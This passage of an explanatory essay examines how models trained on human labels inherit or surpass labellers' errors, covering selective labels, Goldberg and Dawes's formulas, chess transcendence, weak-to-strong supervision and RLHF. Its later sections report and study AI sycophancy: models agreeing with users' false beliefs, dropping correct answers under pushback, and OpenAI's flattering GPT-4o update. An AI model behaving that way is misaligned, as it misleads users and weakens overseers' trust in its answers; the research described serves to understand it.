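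A second approach, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) calls contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. For example, two judges might each see 100 similar defendants, with the lenient judge releasing 90 and the strict judge releasing 80. Researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the ten the program rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. They then compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 the strict judge released. Everyone in the comparison was released, so researchers don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

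Contraction requires the judges' caseloads to be similar. Kleinberg and colleagues could use it in New York because the courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random. Stricter judges jail more defendants than lenient ones do, and so reduce crime. If the stricter judges had followed the program's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing 48.2 per cent as many additional defendants, or a 75.8 per cent larger reduction at the same detention rate.

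This method can test a program that jails more people than a lenient judge does, but not one that would release people whom even the lenient judge jails. The standard statistical correction has a related weakness. If judges release one in ten defendants of a certain kind, researchers can count each released defendant ten times, so that each also represents the nine who were jailed, but they can't do this for a kind of defendant that judges never release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that such gaps are common, because the cases that people find easiest to decide may never enter the data.

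Inconsistent human decisions can be useful to a program trained on outcomes. When a selector occasionally accepts an unlikely candidate, the program can learn how such candidates do. A program trained to copy the decisions, by contrast, has to average out these random errors. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, makes this argument about screening job applications. In his mathematical model, a program can remove the biases in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. If selectors consistently turn down a group, the program will preserve the bias or make it worse.

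Some researchers fill the gap with experts' decisions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers a child-protection hotline, where staff decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The proposed method combines outcome labels with staff decisions, relying on the decisions where staff are consistent with one another. In simulations with selective labels, it did better than training on either kind of label alone in every case except one, which the researchers had identified as its failure mode. The method's weakness is that consistent decisions can still be biased, as at St George's, where the selectors' decisions were predictable enough for a program to match and were also discriminatory.

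Recent work has defined the limits more precisely but has not removed them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that any program could achieve. If the decision-maker saw information that the program lacks, the paper can derive only a range of possible answers, and only for a specific choice of loss functions. A single answer requires two assumptions. The first is that people with the same recorded information have the same chance of selection whatever their outcome would have been, which was not true of the judge who looked for relatives in the courtroom. The second is that every kind of person has some chance of selection, which is not true if a judge never releases a certain kind of defendant.

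### Outcomes that mislead

Outcomes can also measure the wrong thing even when they are recorded for everyone. In a well-known example, American hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and help from specialist nurses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the program's designers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, because insurance records contain exact costs and sick people generally have higher ones.

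*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the program's scores with patients' medical records. The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment in the scheme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. American hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting treatment. The program therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted spending accurately.

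These labels were real costs, not anyone's judgements of the patients. The discrimination came from choosing cost as the outcome to predict. The researchers trained new programs on the same kind of patient information, one to predict costs and another to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the program predicted costs, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted illnesses. The researchers could make this comparison only because the hospital's records contained a better measure of health than cost.

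Programs that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime usually learn from records of later arrests. Courts often have no better measure of reoffending, but arrests depend on the police as well as the defendant. Suppose 20 per cent of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and the police arrest half the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. The arrest rates are 10 and 5 per cent, so a program trained on arrests will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as likely to offend.

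Giving such a program more information can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, published in 2024, uses data on 25,918 felony arrests in one American county to compare a simple model with one that also includes the location of the arrest. Location helps to predict later arrests because police patrol some areas more heavily, but including it can make predictions of offending less accurate. An engineer who tested both models on arrest records would choose the one with location, even if it predicted offending less accurately. Nobody knows how many offences the people in the data committed, so the researchers had to simulate them, and the size of the effect depends on their assumptions.

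Even a missed court date is an imperfect measure of what matters under the law. A court's record may not show whether a defendant fled, forgot the date or couldn't find childcare. Jail prevents all of these absences, but a reminder or a lift to court might prevent many of them at much lower cost.

Good outcome labels would have been hard for St George's to find. Examination results arrive within a few years but don't measure how well someone treats patients. Evidence of that takes much longer to collect, and both exist only for applicants whom some medical school admitted. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest instead collecting new judgements under conditions designed to reduce bias, although they acknowledge that this costs far more than reusing old records. St George's could have asked its selectors to grade a set of forms with the name, sex and place of birth removed, and then fitted the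 program to those grades. The grades would have contained no penalty for a non-European name, but the program could still have learned any prejudice the selectors had about details left on the form, such as the applicant's school.

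## Can a system do better than the people it imitates?

A system that learns only from people's answers can be right more often than any of those people. In the invented hospital, a program that gave the most common label for each film was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a radiologist. Psychologists had found a similar effect in real expert judgements by 1970. Their method copied one expert at a time, so the effect did not depend on combining experts' votes.

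### A formula fitted to one expert

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked how to improve an expert's predictions when nobody has recorded whether past ones were right. He used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients, each of whom a hospital or clinic had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

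For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that multiplied each of the 11 scores by a weight and added up the results. He chose the weights that brought the formula's output as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. The ratings served as the labels, and the diagnoses played no part in the fitting. He then measured how well the ratings and the formula's output each correlated with the diagnoses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

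The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical formula 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas did better in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

A formula can win because it always gives the same rating to the same scores, while a psychologist who is tired or distracted may not. But it also loses any skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that one score matters only when another is high. Goldberg used an equation that sets the gain against the loss. The formula's lead over the psychologist is

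*G* × *R*ₑ × (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

*R*ₑ, the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum of the scores, was 0.46. *R*ₛ, the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the formula fitted to them, averaged 0.77. *G*, which measures how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with the best one, was 0.68. *C* measures whether the psychologist departs from the fitted formula in the right direction on patients whom the best weighted sum misjudges. It was only 0.08, so most of the departures did not help.

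With these values, the formula gains 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072 by being consistent and loses 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046 by discarding the psychologist's subtler skill, so it leads by about 0.03.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than copying one of them, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to this average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the psychologists' inconsistency, so the formula could remove little more, and it still failed to capture their subtler skill.

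Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that a formula fitted to judges' judgements will contain any misconception the judges share about what a piece of information means. Franglen's admissions program at St George's was such a formula. It could remove the selectors' lapses of attention, but it kept their penalty for a non-European name and applied it to every form.

### How much of the judge's skill the formula keeps

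Goldberg's explanation was that a formula captures the expert's policy without the lapses. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tested this by comparing such formulas with formulas whose weights did not come from an expert.

One of his cases was admission to his own department's graduate programme. In 1969 the teaching staff rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the staff's ratings. A formula fitted to predict the committee's ratings from the students' test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their undergraduate college correlated 0.25 with the staff's ratings.

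Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then built 10,000 formulas with random weights. They chose only the sign of each weight, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried putting all the variables on a common scale and weighting them equally. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reports the average correlations for five sets of judgements.

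| What the judges predicted | Judge | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
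| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The formula fitted to the judge predicted better than the judge in all five cases, but it clearly beat random weights only on the ellipses, an artificial task in which people had learned the values from feedback. In the other four cases, using the judges' weights instead of random ones improved the predictions by almost nothing or made them worse. Dawes expressed his view of what this meant for experts in the title of an earlier paper, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

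The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums usually rank people in much the same order. Even if two variables are unrelated, a score that weights the first twice as heavily as the second correlates 0.8 with a score that uses the opposite weighting. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which information to use and whether it should raise or lower a prediction, but bad at combining it. A system that outperforms its labellers may therefore have learned little from them beyond which variables to use and the direction of each one's effect.

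The admissions figures are weak evidence on their own. The committee changed its rating scale from year to year, so its figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students. The staff could rate only students whom the committee had admitted, which is the selective labels problem again. Their ratings were also opinions. But the same pattern appears in studies with other judges and other outcomes.

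Dawes knew of one published exception. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly, and the formulas fitted to their judgments classified 72 per cent correctly. Goldberg pointed out that some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which distort a weighted sum. When he rescaled the ratios and fitted the formulas again, 72 per cent of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they imitated. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly and was more accurate than 31 of the 43 officers.

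### Why sampling from the average can't beat the best expert

Language models learn from many people at once, and they learn a probability for every answer instead of a short list of weights. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when such a model can beat the people it learned from. They say a model transcends its experts if its average score on a task is higher than the best single expert's, not just the average expert's.

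Suppose *k* experts label the same kinds of input equally often. As an earlier section explained, a model that minimises cross-entropy loss learns how frequently each answer occurs. Here, that frequency is the average of the experts' probabilities:

*f*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) × [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)].

If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, each answer is in effect that of an expert picked at random. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' expected scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. This is true no matter how much data the model has or how well it fits that data.

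Engineers can change this result after training by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature τ, a model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a chess model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at 0.1 the first move has a probability above 0.99. As the temperature approaches zero, the model follows the most-common-label rule, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

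For example, three chess players might each know the best move in a different third of all positions and choose at random among ten moves, including the best one, in the rest. Each player then finds the best move 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40 per cent of the time. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other two each pick it with probability 0.1, so its average probability is (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4. Each of the nine other moves has an average probability of (0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. A model that samples from these averages is right 40 per cent of the time, the same as each player. At a temperature near zero, it picks the most probable move, so it is right every time.

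Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature lets a model outperform its experts in cases like this one, where the experts have different strengths. They also prove it for a single expert who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, which is close to Goldberg's explanation of how a formula could beat a psychologist. But lowering the temperature lets a model outperform its experts only if the most common answers score higher than the best expert's do.

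### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where ratings measure skill. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three points in every four games. The researchers took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained separate models on those by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models were small language models that learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

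The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures they no longer outperformed those players, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on at any temperature.

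To see where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the first of these models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance by only about 2 percentage points, from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, but in some positions it rose by more than 5 points. This fits the way weak players lose. They play reasonable moves for a while and then make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. When a model draws moves in proportion to their probability, it eventually copies one of these blunders, but it almost never does so at a low temperature.

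A literal vote is impossible in most chess positions, because after about the sixteenth move nearly every position in the data is unique. The network has to use similar positions to estimate what many players would do. Zhang and colleagues examined its internal representations and found that it grouped positions partly by which side was winning, which suggests that it can apply what it learned from one game to another.

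They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may not resemble a stronger player in the same way. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. This supports the explanation, but the evidence comes from only three models and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. The results would also look much the same if a network of this size, playing without a board, could not get far beyond 1500.

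Low temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that lowering the temperature reduces errors outside chess, but not that the models did better than the people whose writing they learned from. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find.

### Learning from specialists

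People on the internet mostly write about subjects that interest them, so a crowd in which everyone answers every question is a poor description of it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which a model could beat every person it learned from. The model could cancel out their separate errors (denoising), as the chess models did, take each answer from the people who know the subject, or combine facts that no single person knew all of.

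To test these separately, they invented a world of fictional people, places and other things, so that a language model could not already know the answers. Simulated experts wrote short paragraphs of true and false claims about this world. The researchers trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on the paragraphs, then asked it to finish sentences stating facts about the world.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The most common answer was usually right despite so many errors because the experts' mistakes were independent. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many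 wrong ones.

People who don't know a subject often share the same misconception. Suppose ten lawyers in a group of a hundred people know what a law says, and the other ninety all believe the same myth. If everyone writes about the law once, 90 per cent of the text repeats the myth, and the most common answer is wrong. If each lawyer writes about it twenty times and everyone else once, the true account appears 200 times and the myth 90 times, so the most common answer is right even though most people are wrong. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection.

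They prove that with two experts, skill selection can work only if, on average over the questions asked, the expert who writes more about a question also answers it better. In their simulations, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects, but the model could still become highly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. On subjects where uninformed people write the most, such as a popular conspiracy theory, skill selection would favour the wrong answer.

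Skill generalisation, the third of these routes, lets a model answer questions that nobody in the data could. One expert might know who taught a fictional composer, and another might know where that teacher was born. A model that has learned both facts could name the teacher's birthplace when asked about the composer, although neither expert could. To do this, it must have learned a general way of linking facts instead of memorising each answer separately. To keep this test simple, the researchers had the experts write only true facts, so it doesn't show how well a model combines facts when some of them are wrong. Barring lucky accidents, a chain of two facts is right only if both links are, so if each link is independently right 80 per cent of the time, the chain is right about 64 per cent of the time.

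### A strong student with a weak supervisor

A large language model has learned a great deal before it is trained on labels for a particular task, so it might detect some mistakes in those labels. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They were concerned that people might not be able to judge the work of future systems reliably, and used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

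The researchers first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on these labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well the student could have done. They reported how much of the gap in accuracy between the supervisor and this copy the student closed. For example, if the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 75 per cent, and the copy trained on correct labels 90 per cent, the student has closed half the gap.

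The students consistently did better than their supervisors. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, typically closed about half the gap when it learned from a supervisor roughly as capable as GPT-2. The researchers then changed the training so that a confident student could keep its own answer even if the label was different. With this change, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, the model that came before it. Students learned much less well when they had to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, which is what a reward model does.

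The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they repeated some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer errors, and the change that gave more weight to the students' own answers reduced the copying further.

Burns and colleagues warned that using a small model to stand in for human supervisors might give overly optimistic results. Human mistakes are common in the text that language models learn from, so a future model might imitate them much more easily than a large model imitates a small model's mistakes, which are rarer in that text.

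In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how much different language models' mistakes overlap. They found that a student's gains depended heavily on how much its supervisor's knowledge differed from its own. A supervisor that gets the same questions wrong as the student can't correct it on those questions, even if the supervisor is accurate overall. They also found that mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable.

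### Errors that the student can't learn

The most accurate supervisor doesn't always produce the best student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for a simple student that fits a weighted sum of fixed features to the supervisor's labels. Such a student can copy a supervisor's error only if its features can express that error.

Suppose a program learns from a human supervisor's estimates to predict how long a broken wrist will take to heal, given an X-ray. If the supervisor adds a week whenever the X-ray shows a certain faint line, the program can learn to do the same. But if the supervisor adds a week for patients who arrive on a Tuesday, and nothing in the X-ray indicates the day, the program can't learn the habit. With enough examples, it learns only the average effect, a small increase for everyone.

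Li and Cai measure error as the average squared difference between a prediction and the truth. In the simplest version of their model, the student's error is the sum of two parts:

student's error = *A* + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

*A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels, because its features leave out some of what determines the truth. The rest of the supervisor's error doesn't affect the student.

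Their two-dimensional example uses one direction the student can represent and one it can't, with *A* = 2. Two supervisors have errors of 8 and 2, so their average error is 5. In one world, the larger error lies in the direction the student can't represent, and in the other, the two errors swap directions. The table shows the error of a student trained on each supervisor separately.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Student's error if it can't represent the larger error | Student's error if it can |
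|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| More accurate | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Each supervisor has the same accuracy in both worlds, but on average the students do better than their supervisors in one world and worse in the other. In the first world, the less accurate supervisor also trains the better student, so choosing a supervisor by accuracy alone would produce the worse student.

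In this model, the student improves on its supervisors because it can't learn some of their errors. A student able to represent every pattern would have no error of its own, so *A* would be 0, but it would copy the supervisors completely and have an average error of 5. The explanation for GPT-4's success relies instead on what the student already knows. Both explanations could apply to the same system, since training that stops early or favours simple patterns also limits which errors a large network learns.

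The result is mathematically exact but narrow. It assumes squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. A language model whose weights all change during training doesn't meet the second assumption. Li and Cai's experiments all use artificial data. In one of them, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors differ in this way.

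### Errors that every source shares

All of these methods need a source of correct information. Denoising works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, and skill selection works only if the people who know the right answer write about it more than others do. Combining facts requires the facts to be correct. A student model that rejects its supervisor's mistakes must either already have the correct information or be unable to represent the mistakes.

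When people make the same mistakes, a model that imitates them at a low temperature can do worse than any of them. Suppose each of the three chess players still knows the best move in a different third of all positions, but the two who don't know it now make the same blunder instead of choosing at random. Each player is right a third of the time, and so is a model that draws its moves from the average of the three. But in every position the blunder has two votes and the best move has one, so a model at a temperature near zero is wrong every time, even though there is always one player who knows the best move.

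If all the players a program imitates make the same blunder in a position, even a perfect method of choosing among their moves won't avoid it. A program that learns from the results of its own games can discover a better move, but that is no longer imitation.

Comparing the sources can't reveal such an error either. Li and Cai point out that if the truth were larger by *h* and every supervisor's error were smaller by *h*, every label would be the same. In the X-ray example, supervisors who all overestimate healing times by ten days give the same labels as accurate supervisors would if bones took ten days longer to heal. A hospital can't distinguish these two cases from labels alone, however many it collects, so it has to record when some of its patients' wrists have actually healed.

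## What happens when a system is trained to win labellers' approval?

In RLHF, only the reward model imitates labellers, by learning to predict which of two outputs they will choose. Engineers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If labellers tend to make the same mistake, the reward model learns to give that mistake a high score, and the language model can get more reward by making it more often than the labellers do.

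### From predicting choices to pursuing a score

Christiano and colleagues fitted a formula called the Bradley–Terry model to their backflip labels. It turns the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first. If labellers choose the first reply with probability *P*, the gap that fits their choices exactly is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Engineers train the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty that grows as its replies become less like those it gave before. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards replies unlike any that the labellers compared, where the reward model's scores mean little. A setting called β controls the balance, and a high β means a weak penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact solution to this problem:

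*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(β × *r*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of reply *y* to prompt *x*, *p*₀ is the model's probability of giving that reply before this training, and *p* is its probability afterwards, rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to one.

The case of two possible replies shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose one reply agrees with the user and scores *r*ₐ, and the other corrects the user and scores *r*꜀. The model agreed with probability *p*₀ before training and will agree with probability *q* afterwards. Training looks for the *q* that maximises

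*q r*ₐ + (1 − *q*) *r*꜀ − (1/β) × [*q* ln(*q*/*p*₀) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

The part in square brackets measures how far the model has moved from its old behaviour. Setting the slope to zero gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × exp(β(*r*ₐ − *r*꜀)),

so training multiplies the odds of agreement by a factor that grows exponentially with β.

### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

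Suppose a user states a false belief, and labellers prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects the user 60 per cent of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405, so the odds of agreement are multiplied by 1.5 for each unit of β. The table shows how often the model agrees after training, depending on how often it agreed before.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
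|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

In the first row, a β of 1 reproduces the labellers' frequency, as ordinary imitation would. Higher values have the same effect as lowering the temperature of a model that imitates the labellers. The system then almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of labellers prefer, which is useful when the majority is right. If labellers preferred the correction 60 per cent of the time, the same training would raise corrections from 50 to 98 per cent.

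The lower rows show that the model's earlier behaviour also matters. If a model almost never endorses the false belief, it gives few agreeing replies that training could favour. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly disappears when a model is confident of the answer regardless of what the user thinks.

### When training increases agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, looked for its source in existing preference labels. They found that labellers were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. This showed that the labels could reward agreement, but it did not show when training on them would make a model agree more.

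Shapira and colleagues derived the condition. Let *A* be 1 for a reply that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Over the replies the model gives before training, the change in its rate of agreement on a prompt is

Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / E[exp(β*r*)],

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agreeing replies tend to have larger values of exp(β*r*), and E is the average. When β is small, this comes down to whether agreeing replies have a higher average score than correcting ones.

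With a large β, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. For example, if every correcting reply scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 3, the average agreeing reply scores 0.3. If the model initially agrees 50 per cent of the time, training at β = 0.5 lowers agreement to 45 per cent, but training at β = 2 raises it to 85 per cent because the model learns to produce the charming reply.

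Labellers' comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one create a gap between the two replies' scores. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the labellers' choices, the average gap equals the average of ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) over such pairs, where *P* is the probability that the agreeing reply wins. A few strong preferences for a good correction can therefore offset many mild preferences for agreement, even if agreement wins more often. Suppose the agreeing reply has a 60 per cent chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, but only a 1 per cent chance in the tenth because the correction is so clear. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average gap is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.095, which slightly favours correction.

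Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, since that person is the most likely to hold the belief behind the prompt. If labellers reward agreement with users on both sides of a dispute, a reward model can learn to reward agreement itself.

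To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong answer or a user's objection to the right answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This figure might be different if the model had not been told whether to endorse or correct the mistake.

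The researchers then tested best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score. As *N* increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The researchers had sorted the prompts using replies from a different model, so the result shows that the reward model's bias carries over from one model's replies to another's. But they used the same kind of score to sort the prompts and to select the answers, so some match between the two is unsurprising.

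Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the two-reply example, a penalty of 0.405 would cancel the gap and leave agreement at 50 per cent. They prove that the penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model that stops agreement from rising, but they have not tested it in training. To apply it, engineers need a reliable way to detect agreement and, during training, must know which beliefs are false.

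### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference labels can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because some of it appears in models that were never trained on them. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models, trained only to predict text, to finished assistants. On multiple-choice questions, they measured each model's lead, meaning the log-odds of its own answer over the one a user suggests, and how much the suggestion reduced that lead. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 2 points changes the model's answer if the lead was 1, but not if it was 4.

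Every base model gave weight to a claim placed before the question, and usually more to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable stranger. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Later training made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives two to twenty times larger, so the models changed their answers less often even where the suggestion shifted their preferences as much as before. A low rate of changed answers is therefore weak evidence that a model gives the user's claim little weight. A large lead also makes a model less likely to correct a wrong answer.

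The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered, without giving a reason or another answer. Base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version that Yao and colleagues could compare with its base model gave them up more often. The finished assistants gave up more than half of their correct answers on questions where the correct answer's lead was smallest, and between 6 and 52 per cent, depending on the model, where it was largest.

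This tendency to give way was already present after supervised training on demonstrations. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest at that stage, and training on preference labels reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, whose base model could not be compared, it grew with each further stage. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, which is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' condition. The main tests covered models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

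### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

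OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to justify its release, so it was a poor check for errors that training on approval had introduced. OpenAI made several changes at once and did not report how much each contributed to the sycophancy, so its explanation is plausible but not an experimental result.

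### How consistent are preference labels?

Even labellers who compare replies carefully don't always make the same choice twice. The effect on training depends on whether their inconsistency is random. Random errors weaken any preference labellers share, good or bad, but do not reverse it. Suppose labellers would prefer the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time, but a random fifth of their choices are recorded the wrong way round. The recorded preference is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 per cent. The reward gap shrinks from 0.405 to 0.241, and at β = 10 the model agrees 92 per cent of the time instead of 98.

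*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use remembered information about a user, provides the most direct measurement of how consistently people judge replies. Ten participants judged the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74 per cent where they had first called one reply much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. If there were only two possible answers, people who give their usual answer 80 per cent of the time would be expected to agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Ten people are too few for a general estimate.

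Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined scores out of 100 instead of choices between replies. They looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of these pairs. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36 per cent, but some of those pairs differed in meaning. Among pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 17 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

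Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such labels don't record a preference, because people make up an opinion when asked for one they don't have. They also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and that removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, so a tendency to give extreme ratings could explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings. The researchers leave open whether removing these labellers would improve a reward model.

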